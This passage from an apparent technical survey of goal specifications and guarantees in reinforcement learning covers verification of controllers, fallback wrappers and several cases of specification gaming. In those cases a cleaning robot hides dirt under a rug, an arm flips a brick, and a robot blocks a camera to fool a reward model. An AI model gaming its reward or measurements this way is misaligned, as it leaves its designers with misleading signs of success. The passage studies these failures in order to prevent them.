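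In practice, p works more like a tuning parameter than a probability. On the noisy hopping robot, the robot barely moved at p = 0. Settings from 0.1 to 0.7 all gave high reach rates at a moderate cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose sharply and the reach rate improved little. An operator who needs a 95 percent chance of reaching the goal would have to measure the finished policy's reach rate.

### Crashing after arrival

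A lander can meet a reach-avoid requirement and still crash after reaching its target. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem in a small grid world, where a reach-avoid learner steers around an obstacle to the target but may end up where a later collision is unavoidable.

They call the stronger requirement *reach-always-avoid*: reach the goal, and stay safe both before and after. They solve it in two steps, here in Hsu and colleagues' sign convention:

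1. Find the *avoid value* of every state, which is the lowest that the worst failure margin can be if the controller does nothing but stay safe from then on.
2. Solve an ordinary reach-avoid problem in which the target margin is replaced by the larger of the target margin and the avoid value.

Suppose one part of the target has a target margin of −0.5, but a lander that arrives there is bound to crash with a failure margin of 1. That part's new margin is 1, so it no longer counts as a target. Another part has a target margin of −0.2 and an avoid value of −0.3. Its new margin is −0.2, so the lander learns to aim there.

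A similar construction handles two goals in either order, which Sharpless and colleagues call *reach-reach*. At each goal, the new margin also includes the best target margin the robot can still achieve for the other. This prevents the problem with the shelf, where a robot finished one stage in a position that ruined the next. The construction needs no automaton, although the policy still needs a record of what has been achieved. So far the method covers two objectives, and Sharpless and colleagues leave the theory needed for longer specifications to future work.

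They tested their algorithm, DOHJ-PPO, in four simulated environments, including one in which an F-16 has to enter a block of airspace without crashing afterwards. It ranked first or second in success rate on every task. Most rival methods often achieved one of the two objectives, but few achieved both.

The proofs again assume predictable dynamics. When Sharpless and colleagues added noise to a running robot, DOHJ-PPO generally still outperformed the other methods on reach-reach. On reach-always-avoid, it outperformed the next-best method by 8 to 22 percent until the noise was so strong that every method did equally badly. These figures come from the best of three training runs for each method, so a typical run would probably do worse.

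### The price of using margins

The margins have to be designed by hand, and their units matter, as with the gripper in the toast task, because the value compares the target margin directly with the failure margin. If the designer measures one in metres and the other in centimetres, the sign of the exact value still shows whether a run succeeded, but a different successful run may score highest.

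With discounting, the size of the margins also matters, because large positive margins on the way can hide a small negative one at the end. For this reason, So and colleagues set the margin inside the goal to −300 in all their tasks. This only partly solves the problem, because the score on arrival can't fall below the negative of the leftover budget. At the smallest workable budget almost nothing is left over, so the signal of success is weakest where the algorithm has to detect it.

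A value based on extremes also leaves out the rest of the flight. A lander that passes within 0.2 of a rock once gets the same score as one that stays that close to the rocks for its whole flight. The value doesn't reward a smooth flight or, apart from the discount, a quick one. The designer has to add any such preference as a penalty or another requirement.

The behaviour is worst when the lander can't reach its target safely. In Hsu and colleagues' formula, where lower scores are better, a lander that hovers safely 3 units from the target scores 3. One that hits a rock 2 units from the target, with a failure margin of 0.5, scores 2, so the learner should choose the crash. A designer who wants the lander to stay safe when it can't arrive has to state that separately or change the value. Under Pan and colleagues' value, hovering is better than crashing, because endless hovering scores 0 and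 a state that leads to a certain crash has a positive score.

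## Aerospace controllers and fallback policies: securing arrival outside the reward

A policy that reaches its goal in 100 out of 100 test runs could still have a failure rate of up to 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and the tests give no information about untested starting positions. Building the reward from the goal doesn't change this. The lunar lander in the previous section learned from a reach-avoid value backed by a theorem, yet its network had a false-success rate of 20 percent. Manganaris and colleagues point out that neither reward functions nor demonstrations guarantee how a trained policy behaves.

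Engineers who need more than test results can try to prove that the trained network will reach the goal. Alternatively, they can keep a controller already known to reach the goal and let it take over from the learned one.

### Making a spacecraft controller easier to check

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that a simulated 12 kg spacecraft would reach another craft it has to dock with. The spacecraft moves in a plane, and a neural network sets its thrust in two directions. It must enter a 0.7-metre-wide square around the other craft and keep its speed below 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 metres per second for every metre between them.

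Their verifier, Marabou, takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It either finds an input that breaks the condition or proves that there is none. It works best with networks made of *ReLU* units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit has only two cases, but the number of combinations doubles with every unit, and every known method can take very long in the worst case.

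Mandal and colleagues started from an existing benchmark controller and made four changes to the way it was trained:

- They shrank the task. The craft started within 5 metres of its target instead of 150, and had to come within 0.25 metres instead of 0.5, so that it would learn to fly well close to the target.
- They removed two of the network's inputs, the craft's speed and its current speed limit, because they thought these made odd trajectories more likely. The network kept the position and velocity.
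- They changed the reward for getting closer. It now used the *Manhattan distance* d = |x| + |y|, which is easier for the verifier than straight-line distance. Each step earned the change in 2·2^(−d/5) + 2·2^(−d/0.5). The first term matters at a range of metres and the second at a range of centimetres.
- They cut the network's two hidden layers from 256 units each to 20 and switched to ReLU units.

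The requirement still influenced the reward, because Mandal and colleagues rewarded progress in the same quantity that they planned to check. Apart from discounting, this reward has the form of potential-based shaping, so flying in a loop earns no net reward.

### Progress over several steps

The usual way to prove a liveness property is to find a *ranking function*, a number that keeps falling and can't fall forever. Distance to the goal is the obvious candidate, but a working controller may have to increase it for a while. *k-induction* allows for this by checking sequences of k steps from an arbitrary state.

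Suppose a robot repeatedly backs up 1 metre and then drives 3 metres forward. If it starts 10 metres from its goal, its distances are 10, 11, 8, 9, 6 and so on. A one-step check fails because the distance can rise from 10 to 11, but a two-step check succeeds because any two consecutive steps bring the robot 2 metres closer, whether it backs up first (10 to 8) or drives forward first (11 to 9). It therefore arrives after five pairs of steps. The proof has to cover only these two cases, however long the journey is.

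The spacecraft is harder because it may start out drifting away from its target and have to brake first. Mandal and colleagues therefore required that, after k steps, at least one of the Manhattan distance and the sum of the two speeds, |vₓ| + |v_y|, has fallen by a fixed amount ε. If the distance never fell, the sum of the speeds would have to keep falling. Starting from 0.4 with an ε of 0.01, it could fall at most 40 times because it can't be negative, so the craft must eventually move closer.

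The verifier checks the requirement by searching for a state from which neither number has fallen after k steps. If it finds one, the program tries the next k, up to 20. Each query contains k copies of the network and of the equations of motion, so a 12-step check involves 480 hidden units rather than 40. Mandal and colleagues covered positions up to 25 metres away and speeds up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction. They first split these ranges into 25 regions, then subdivided any that took too long to check.

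The verifier proved the requirement in all 71 regions. The k it needed ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. The median region took 1.8 seconds to verify and the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions close to the target were the hardest to verify.

The original controller, with 512 hidden units, had failed this check. Verification was slow, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k that Mandal and colleagues tried. In one counterexample, the craft starts almost at rest about 0.7 metres from its target, moves steadily away and turns back only after many steps. It might still have docked eventually, since a failed check shows only that the controller doesn't make progress in the way the engineers specified. The researchers responded by training a controller that flies more directly.

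### Moving closer is not arriving

The requirement they proved doesn't guarantee docking, as they acknowledge. A craft could alternate forever between two states, 3 metres away at 0.2 metres per second and 4 metres away at 0.1 metres per second. It slows down each time it leaves the nearer state and gets closer each time it leaves the farther one, so it meets the requirement at every step but never docks.

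Mandal and colleagues leave to future work a further property they would have to prove, that once the craft starts moving closer, it gets at least ε closer within k steps. As stated, even this isn't enough, because the alternating craft also comes a full metre closer on every inward leg. It would be enough to show that from every state outside the docking region, the craft later gets at least ε closer than it is in that state. The alternating craft doesn't have this property, because it never gets closer than 3 metres.

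For the argument to work, the requirement must also hold wherever the craft goes, but the verifier checked it only within the chosen range of positions and speeds.

### Certificates that prove arrival

Mandal and colleagues got further with a *Lyapunov barrier certificate*. This is a function V that assigns a number to every state, like a ranking function, but a second neural network learns it, so the engineer doesn't have to guess which quantity will fall. It has to meet four conditions, for some numbers α > β ≥ γ and ε > 0:

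1. V is never below γ.
2. V is at most β in every starting state.
3. V is at least α in every unsafe state.
4. If V is at most β and the craft isn't at its goal, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

With β = 10, γ = 0, α = 12 and ε = 0.5, V starts at 10 or less and falls by at least 0.5 per step. The craft must therefore reach its goal within 20 steps, or V would drop below 0. It can't become unsafe on the way, because V would have to rise to 12. The alternating craft can't have a certificate, since V would have to fall on both legs and still return to its old value.

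The controller and the certificate learn together. The training loss penalises violations of the last three conditions at sampled states. The certificate trains alone for the first few rounds, because a random one would disturb the controller. Marabou then looks for violations among all the states, not only the sampled ones, and any it finds go into the training data with extra weight. The cycle repeats until Marabou finds none. (The first condition needs no training, because a network computed with finite precision has a lowest output.)

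Mandal and colleagues report that certificates established both safety and arrival for the docking task, and call these their most complete results. Three methods that track sets of states failed. One divided the states into a grid of cells and drew an arrow wherever the craft could pass from one cell to another. Every cell had a path leading out of the grid. Such a path can join movements that start from different points in the same cell, so perhaps no real craft could follow it, but this method can't rule it out.

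A proof about the simulated craft also applies to a real one only to the extent that the equations of motion are accurate, and these equations are a linear approximation.

### Repair, and the limits of scale

The docking task has four state variables, and scaling back up from 5 metres to the benchmark's 150 was still unfinished in 2024. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, still describe systems with more variables as their most important challenge. Their program, ReachECO, repairs controllers that fail verification, provided they divide the states into cells and choose one action per cell. It calculates every state the controller might lead to and, if some are unsafe, works backwards to find cells where a different action would have prevented this.

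In one example from Kresse and colleagues, a simulated car did nothing unsafe in 1,000 runs, but the verifier couldn't rule out a violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the car then passed verification. Kresse and colleagues can't say whether the possible violation was a rare event that the runs missed or a result of the verifier's cautious approximations.

ReachECO also repaired three controllers for a two-dimensional docking task. It changed 3,309 cells in the controller that had behaved least safely, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. But it certified only that the craft stays safe until it docks, so a craft that stayed safe but never docked would also pass.

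### Handing over to a controller that works

For many machines, engineers already have a controller that reaches the goal, though perhaps slowly or wastefully. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) uses such a controller as a fallback for a learned policy. The method, CALF-Wrapper, needs no further training and no model of the machine. It is simpler than a related earlier algorithm, CALF ("critic as a Lyapunov function"), which keeps learning while it runs and solves an optimisation problem at every step.

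The wrapper uses the learned policy's *critic*, a network that estimates the future return from the current state. Many learning algorithms train one anyway. The wrapper keeps a record of the critic's value, which starts at the value of the first state. If the current value beats the record by at least a threshold ν, the learned policy acts and the record rises to the new value. Otherwise the fallback acts. Here is an example with ν = 1:

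| Step | Critic's value | Record so far | Controller that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.0 | −10.0 | Fallback |
| 1 | −8.5 | −10.0 | Learned policy |
| 2 | −8.0 | −8.5 | Fallback |
| 3 | −7.2 | −8.5 | Learned policy |
| 4 | −9.0 | −7.2 | Fallback |

On its own, this rule would often interrupt a good policy because of small errors in the critic. Malaniya and colleagues therefore add a random relaxation. When the critic test fails at step t, the learned policy still acts with probability p·λᵗ, where p is at most 1 and λ is below 1. When λ is close to 1, the learned policy acts more often, which usually delays the fallback. Inside the goal set, the fallback always acts.

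### Why the fallback gets the last word

The theorem guarantees that if the fallback reaches the goal with probability at least p from every state, the wrapped controller does too. The proof relies on the learned policy getting only finitely many turns. In the example, if the critic's value can't exceed 0, the record can rise by 1 at most ten times. The relaxation probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the random turns stop too. After the learned policy's last turn, the fallback runs alone.

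This requires an upper limit on the critic's output, which Malaniya and colleagues impose by clipping, but the critic doesn't have to be accurate. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 200 times ν, the wrapped controllers still reached the goal in every run. The return dropped sharply in only two of the four test tasks, and only at the highest noise level.

The assumption about the fallback is much stronger, because the fallback has to work from every state, including any state the learned policy might leave the machine in. A balancing controller that can't pick the robot up after a fall doesn't qualify. The wrapper doesn't check for collisions or other violations, so it secures liveness but not safety.

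The theorem also doesn't limit how long arrival takes; it guarantees only that the distance to the goal eventually shrinks to zero. Episodes of the pendulum task last 200 steps, and under the most permissive setting, λ = 0.99948, the learned policy still has a 90 percent chance of being randomly given control at the last step. Malaniya and colleagues prove a second theorem that bounds the arrival time under stronger assumptions, but they don't calculate these bounds for their tests.

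The limit on the number of record-breaking turns can also be too high to matter in practice. The pendulum's ν is about 0.0155, so if the critic's value started at −100, it could set a new record about 6,450 times, but an episode has only 200 steps.

### Four simulated tasks

Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on a pendulum and on a cart that has to swing up a pole. They also tested it on an underwater vehicle that should reach an opening at the surface without crossing a contaminated zone, and on a robot that can collect a treasure before going to its goal. For comparison, they trained policies with a Lagrange multiplier that penalised failure to reach the goal, the technique described in the section on adjusting rewards.

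The table gives returns for well-trained policies in three of the tasks, averaged over 100 runs each. The brackets show the share of runs that ended in the goal. Rewards in these tasks are never positive, so returns closer to zero are better. In the "Guarded" setting, random turns make up about 10 percent of the episode.

| Task | Learned policy | Fallback | Wrapper, Guarded | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
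| Pendulum | −341 (77%) | −373 (100%) | −203 (100%) | −274 (100%) |
| Cart and pole | −625 (92%) | −763 (100%) | −481 (100%) | −557 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle | −539 (100%) | −660 (100%) | −498 (100%) | −577 (100%) |

The wrapped controller had a better average return than either of its two parts in all three tasks, although its lead over the learned policy wasn't statistically significant for the cart. With the treasure robot, the Guarded wrapper also did better than its fallback, averaging +33 against −30, and both arrived in every run. The Lagrangian policy arrived in 99 percent of runs and had a lower return than the wrapper.

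The fallback's contribution is clearer with half-trained policies. This table gives the percentage of runs that ended in the goal. Ignoring the rule that the fallback acts inside the goal, random turns make up at least 50 percent of the episode in the Balanced setting and at least 70 percent in the High setting. The fallback alone scored 100 percent in every task.

| Task | Learned policy | Guarded | Balanced | High | Lagrangian |
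|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0 | 100 | 94 | 44 | 70 |
| Cart and pole | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Underwater vehicle | 1 | 100 | 97 | 73 | 100 |
| Treasure robot | 3 | 100 | 81 | 5 | 95 |

The same theorem covers all three wrapper settings. The 5 percent in the last row doesn't contradict it, because the episode ended before the fallback had enough time to reach the goal. An engineer who needs the system to arrive by a deadline therefore has to choose λ by testing, which again provides evidence that it will arrive on time but doesn't prove it.

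The wrapper doesn't prevent low returns. With a poorly trained policy, the Guarded underwater vehicle always arrived, but its average return was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback alone. Across all tasks and settings, wrapping a poorly trained policy gave a significantly worse return than the fallback in 15 of 24 comparisons and a better return in one. Wrapping a well-trained policy gave a better return in 23 of 24.

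Malaniya and colleagues chose Guarded for the comparison with the Lagrangian policies because it had done best in these same tests, a choice that slightly favours the wrapper. The fully trained Lagrangian policies also reached the goal almost every time, and they need no fallback when they run. Poorly trained ones reached it in 0, 97, 1 and 79 percent of runs across the four tasks, whereas the Guarded wrapper always reached it. All of these results come from simulation.

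### When the reward pulls away from the goal

Malaniya and colleagues assume that the reward has a local maximum somewhere in the goal set. They add that reaching the goal should be worthwhile in terms of the return, since otherwise maximising the return can conflict with reaching the goal.

The treasure robot comes close to such a conflict. The treasure is worth 50 points, while the penalty for distance is at most 0.05 per step inside the goal set, so a near miss probably loses the robot few points. With the well-trained policy, the High setting averaged 34.0 points and the Guarded setting 33.3, so returns alone would favor High. But High ended in the goal in only 6 percent of runs, while Guarded did so in every run.

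A local maximum doesn't prevent the conflict. In the toy boat race, no single event earns more than crossing the finish line, but circling first still earns the most reward overall. Suppose a wrapper combined that boat's policy with a simple autopilot that steers to the finish. While the boat circles, the critic's value stops reaching new highs, so the autopilot controls more and more of the steps and eventually brings the boat to the finish. Until then, any step randomly given to the original policy can take the boat back towards the lagoon, so it could easily exceed a 250-step limit.

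### Steering a robot foundation model

When a requirement has a deadline, the test must instead be whether the robot can still meet it after the next action. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) applies this test to robot foundation models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. The instruction might be to find a laptop, while a separate STL formula requires the robot to reach a charger within 60 steps.

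The models they use assign a probability to each of a few actions. For each action, the method simulates the robot taking it and then following a second policy designed only to satisfy the formula. If that run would break the formula, the method sets the action's probability to zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. For example, if the model gives "ahead" 0.6, "left" 0.3 and "right" 0.1, and moving ahead would make the charger unreachable in time, "left" gets 0.75 and "right" 0.25. Yüksel and Aksaray show that this is the smallest possible change to the model's choices, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

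The robot provably always satisfies the formula if the simulation predicts its movements exactly and the second policy can satisfy the formula from the robot's starting position. The second policy may itself come from reinforcement learning. Because nothing in the model is random, one simulated run is enough to show whether that policy works from a given starting position.

In the main test, a simulated household robot had to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others while it looked for a laptop. Yüksel and Aksaray tried three foundation models, each with two second policies, for 200 runs per combination. Every run satisfied the formula with the method, and none did without it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot also found the laptop.

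| Foundation model | Unmodified | With funnel-based policy | With TGPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5 | 71.5 | 59.0 |
| PoliFormer | 100.0 | 97.5 | 85.0 |
| FLaRe | 100.0 | 99.0 | 95.5 |

SPOC lost the most, probably because it learned only by imitating expert routes and performs poorly when the method pushes it off them. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning. The choice of second policy also matters, because the method must block more actions when that policy can recover from fewer situations.

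The perfect score matches the proof, but the test met the proof's conditions. The robot was a point moving on a known map, and the simulation used to check actions was exact. A real robot's wheels can slip, so the simulation may not match its motion. If no permitted action is left, the method hands control to the second policy, with no guarantee that this policy can still succeed.

### What has to exist beforehand

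These methods require more than a reward, which a designer can write for almost any task that a program can score. Verification needs equations of motion and a network small enough to analyse. In the docking example, the engineers had to change the inputs, the reward and the network before verification succeeded. The wrapper needs no equations while it runs, but someone has to know that the fallback works. Yüksel and Aksaray's method needs both a model of the robot's movement and a policy that already satisfies the formula.

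This limits the fallback approach to tasks where learning improves on an existing solution. If nobody can yet make a humanoid robot cross rough ground, there is nothing to fall back on. Where a controller exists, learning can improve on it considerably. In the pendulum task, wrapping a well-trained policy cut the average cost by almost half compared with the fallback alone.

An engineer could also prove arrival for a small network and use it as the fallback for a larger one that is too big to verify. Neither Mandal and colleagues nor Malaniya and colleagues try this. The main difficulty would be that a proof for the docking controller covers a limited range of positions and speeds, while the wrapper's theorem needs a fallback that works wherever the larger network might take the craft. The engineer would have to ensure that control switched to the small network before the craft left the verified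 range, which the critic test doesn't do.

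## A cleaning robot that hides dirt: what a specification must observe

A proof of arrival or a fallback policy only works if a program can tell whether the system has reached its goal. For a docking spacecraft, the program can tell from position and speed. For a robot that cleans a room, the easiest thing to measure may be whether the room looks clean, and the robot can make it look clean by hiding the dirt.

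Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulates this problem in a small world called CleaningGridWorld. The room is a grid of 25 cells, with dirt in four cells and a bin in one. The robot can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. It can hold only one unit of dirt at a time. Vacuuming picks up the dirt in the robot's cell or, at the bin, empties the robot. An episode lasts 40 steps.

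A sensor counts the cells that are empty or covered. Its score starts at 20 and can reach 24. The designer wants disposals, meaning units of dirt put in the bin. Covering a unit or picking it up raises the sensor score by 1, but carrying it to the bin adds nothing.

Osei first ran two hand-coded policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that took dirt to the bin averaged 3.6 disposals and a sensor score of 23.9. The policy that covered all its dirt had a slightly higher average score, 24.0, even though it disposed of none.

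### Training with and without a penalty

Osei then trained a controller on changes in the sensor score, with potential-based shaping to guide it toward the dirt and the bin. In its final run, the controller scored 23, covered two units of dirt and disposed of none.

The revised reward subtracts 2 points whenever the robot covers dirt, and 2 points if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Covering a unit now earns 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than leaving the unit alone.

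| | Sensor score only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Units disposed of | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Cover actions | 2 | 0 |
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Demonstrations | Apparently none | 20 episodes, half of every training batch |

The penalised robot stopped covering dirt, but this can't be attributed to the penalty alone. As the last two rows show, the robot also trained for 60 percent longer and learned from recordings of a policy that delivers dirt to the bin. Osei describes these demonstrations only as part of the remedy, so the first controller presumably had none.

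The demonstrations mattered. In an earlier version, the program stored them together with the robot's own experience and eventually overwrote them. The number of disposals then fell back toward the unpenalised robot's, even though the penalty was still in place. To isolate the penalty's effect, Osei would have to train one controller with only the penalty and another with only the demonstrations, for the same number of episodes. The published comparison also includes only one layout and one final run of each controller.

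### Where each unit of dirt ends up

Osei shows that the penalised events account exactly for the difference between what the sensor reports and what the robot achieves. Each unit of dirt has one of four fates:

| What happens to the unit | Sensor gain | Disposals | Penalised events |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot puts it in the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot is still carrying it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
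| The robot never touches it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the sensor gain equals the disposals plus the penalised events, so the totals for an episode are equal too:

sensor gain = disposals + penalised events.

(Osei's proof leaves out the last row, but the identity survives because all its entries are zero.)

This identity lets us check the reported results. The penalised robot raised the sensor score from 20 to 23 with two disposals, so there was one penalised event. It covered nothing, so it must have been carrying a unit when the episode ended. Osei reports one such event but says the robot abandoned no dirt, which can't be right. The fourth unit was still on the floor.

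The figures for the unpenalised robot are inconsistent. A final score of 23 means a gain of 3, but Osei reports a gain of 2, which matches the two cover actions. If the score is right, the robot was also carrying a unit at the end and there were three penalised events. If the gain is right, the final score should be 22.

### What the penalty already knows

Osei emphasises that the robot never receives the number of disposals as a training signal, as in a real deployment where nobody can measure the true objective. But because of the identity, a program with access to the sensor gain and the penalised events can calculate the number of disposals by subtraction. If the penalty were 1 instead of 2, the robot's total reward, before shaping and discounting, would equal the number of disposals.

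The method could still be useful where bad behaviour is easier to detect than success. For example, the robot's own command log records each use of the cover action, but a bin might need a new sensor to register a delivery. However, the designer has to list every way the robot could gain sensor points without disposing of dirt. If it could also push dirt under a sofa, it would gain 1 sensor point with no penalty, and the identity would fail.

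The discount factor of 0.95 also weakens the penalty for carrying dirt at the end. A robot that picks up a unit 30 steps before the end gets 1 point immediately, while the later penalty of 2 counts as only 0.43. Carrying the unit until time runs out is therefore worth more than leaving it on the floor, although delivering it is worth even more. The network's inputs don't include the time either, so the controller can't base its actions on whether enough steps remain to reach the bin.

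Osei also proposes a hard limit of K penalised events per episode, which would guarantee at least (sensor gain − K) disposals. This variant is untested. A program could enforce part of the limit by blocking the cover action, but it would also have to stop the robot from picking up dirt it has no time to deliver. The limit is a safety property, so a robot that never moves satisfies it.

### "Looks clean" and "delivered"

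To rule out the motionless robot, the designer needs a liveness requirement. Here are two candidates, applied to four possible runs:

| What the robot does | "Every cell eventually looks clean" | "Every unit is eventually delivered" |
|---|---|---|
| Covers all four units | met | broken |
| Delivers three and ends up carrying the fourth | met | broken |
| Never moves | broken | broken |
| Delivers all four | met | met |

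Both requirements have the same logical form, but only the second blocks the exploit. Adding a deadline to the first or making its formula more elaborate would not help as long as "looks clean" is still true of a cell with a rug over the dirt.

The second requirement works only if a program can detect delivery. This is easy in the simulator, because the program that moves the dirt also stores its position. A real robot might use a scale under the bin, but the scale would also register a robot leaning on the bin. If a reliable delivery sensor exists, the designer can reward deliveries directly and use the camera only for guidance during training, if at all.

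### A flipped brick and a false grasp

Two robotics cases from 2017 show how a measurement can stop matching what it is meant to measure. In the first, Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*). The arm learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone, so they added smaller rewards for earlier stages, including 0.25 for grasping the brick.

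The researchers counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, reasoning that this was possible only if the arm was holding it. In one version of the reward, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which was the bottom face according to Google DeepMind's account. Turning the brick upside down raises that face, so the arm learned to flip the brick instead of lifting it.

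The flip would have satisfied a requirement to "eventually grasp the brick" that used the same test for a grasp, but not a requirement to "eventually stack the bricks" with a sound test for stacking. Popov and colleagues also trained on the stacking reward alone, which left no grasping reward to exploit. They started each episode at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the learner often began close to success. It learned to stack within a million steps of experience. However, this method requires a working controller or a human demonstrator first.

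The other case comes from OpenAI's work on learning from human preferences. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but placed itself between the object and the camera. From that viewpoint, a hand in front of an object looks like a hand holding it, so the robot fooled the *reward model*, a network trained to predict which behaviour people prefer. A second camera or a touch sensor could have shown the difference, but a more precise definition of "grasp" would not have helped a program that received only the same image.

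### Sensors that are sometimes wrong

Even a measurement of the right thing can contain errors, and these matter most for rare events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a robot fetching coffee in an office of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. Its coffee sensor is right 99 percent of the time. Over 10,800 visits spread evenly across the cells, the robot would be at a machine 200 times, and the sensor would detect it 198 times. In the other 10,600 visits, the sensor would give 106 false alarms. The robot would therefore be at a machine in only 198 of the 304 visits where the sensor detects one, or 65 percent.

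A reward machine can handle this by storing a probability for each stage of the task. After one detection, the probability that the robot has its coffee is 65 percent. But if the robot stays in the same cell and the program counts the same reading again as new evidence, the probability rises to 88 percent and then 96 percent, even though the robot has no new information.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulations in which this error changed what a robot did. In the first, a mining robot had to dig up gold but couldn't tell it from iron pyrite. If a cell has a 30 percent chance of containing gold, digging there twice raises the estimated chance of having found some to 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. The trained robot kept digging in the same cell. In the second, a robot had to clean a kitchen before leaving the house.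 Each chore had a small chance of being done already, and the program compounded that chance at every step. The robot often stayed in the foyer while its estimated chance that the kitchen was clean kept rising.

Training used the true reward, and waiting in the foyer earned nothing, so these robots weren't hacking their reward. The faulty estimate was an input to the policy. If the reward depended on the estimate, the robot could earn reward by waiting. Parac and colleagues compute rewards from such estimates, but they report that the repeated-reading error had little practical effect in their tests.

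A simpler program that turns each reading into a definite yes or no caused a different problem with a simulated car. The car had only a forward-facing camera, so it couldn't see the traffic light when it reversed into a junction. It often ran red lights in reverse, which got it through the junction faster.

The best method Li, Chen and colleagues tested estimates the current stage from the robot's whole history, using a network that learns which readings repeat old information. It performed almost as well as a controller with perfect information about the relevant facts. But the network needs training examples labelled with the true stage, so someone must be able to observe those facts reliably during training.

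Parac and colleagues' method doesn't need those labels, and it learns the reward machine from noisy runs. In its main tests, it solved five of six simulated tasks at every noise level, while an earlier method that ignores noise got much worse as noise increased. The noisiest setting, called 80 percent confidence, apparently means that when the sensor reports a detection, it is correct 80 percent of the time. In the 108-cell office, that would require a sensor that is right about 99.5 percent of the time overall. The method also assumes that the robot knows for certain when it has completed the whole task, for example because a person checks, which for the cleaning robot would mean looking in the bin.

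### When two rewards disagree

Skalse and colleagues give a formal definition of the risk in rewarding a substitute for the true objective. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under one reward function and J₂ its expected return under another. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score on one reward and lowers it on the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

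Their example is another cleaning robot, which should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the designer rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although its true reward is lower, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because leaving out one room never reverses the order of two cleaning plans.

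This works only if the robot's policy is deterministic. Suppose one policy always cleans just the bedroom, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 percent of the time. The first scores higher on the designer's reward, 1 to 0.9, but the second scores higher on the true reward, 1.9 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The same is true if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are allowed. But with a finite set of policies, every reward is unhackable with respect to at least one other reward that is neither equivalent to it nor constant.

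This limits what a designer can achieve by adding a goal term to a flawed reward. The sum is still a reward function, so unless it ranks all policies as the true objective does, some change in behaviour will raise the score and make the true result worse. Osei's penalised reward is hackable in this sense. Ignoring shaping and discounting, a robot that delivers two units and covers two scores 4 − 4 = 0, while one that delivers a single unit and leaves the rest scores 1, even though it disposes of less dirt. Still, delivering all four units is best under both the penalised reward and the true one, and a householder may well prefer visible dirt to hidden dirt.

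Skalse and colleagues stress that their definition is strict and that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking, because a learner may never come across the problematic policies. They cite a 2022 study by Pan and others, who deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found that training led to reward hacking in five.

For practical protection, Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the available policies, limiting how hard the learner optimises, or not relying on reward maximisation at all. A goal-reaching specification can restrict the policies if it acts as a constraint instead of adding points to the reward. In CleaningGridWorld, if the robot can neither cover dirt nor end an episode carrying any, the sensor gain equals the number of disposals and the two rewards agree completely. Allowing one penalised event per episode is still safe if the robot behaves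 the same way every time, because the extra sensor point can offset at most one missing disposal. But a robot that delivers one or two units with equal probability and always covers one more averages a sensor gain of 2.5, more than the 2 it would get for reliably delivering two. A program can enforce either limit only if it detects every cover action and knows what the robot is carrying.
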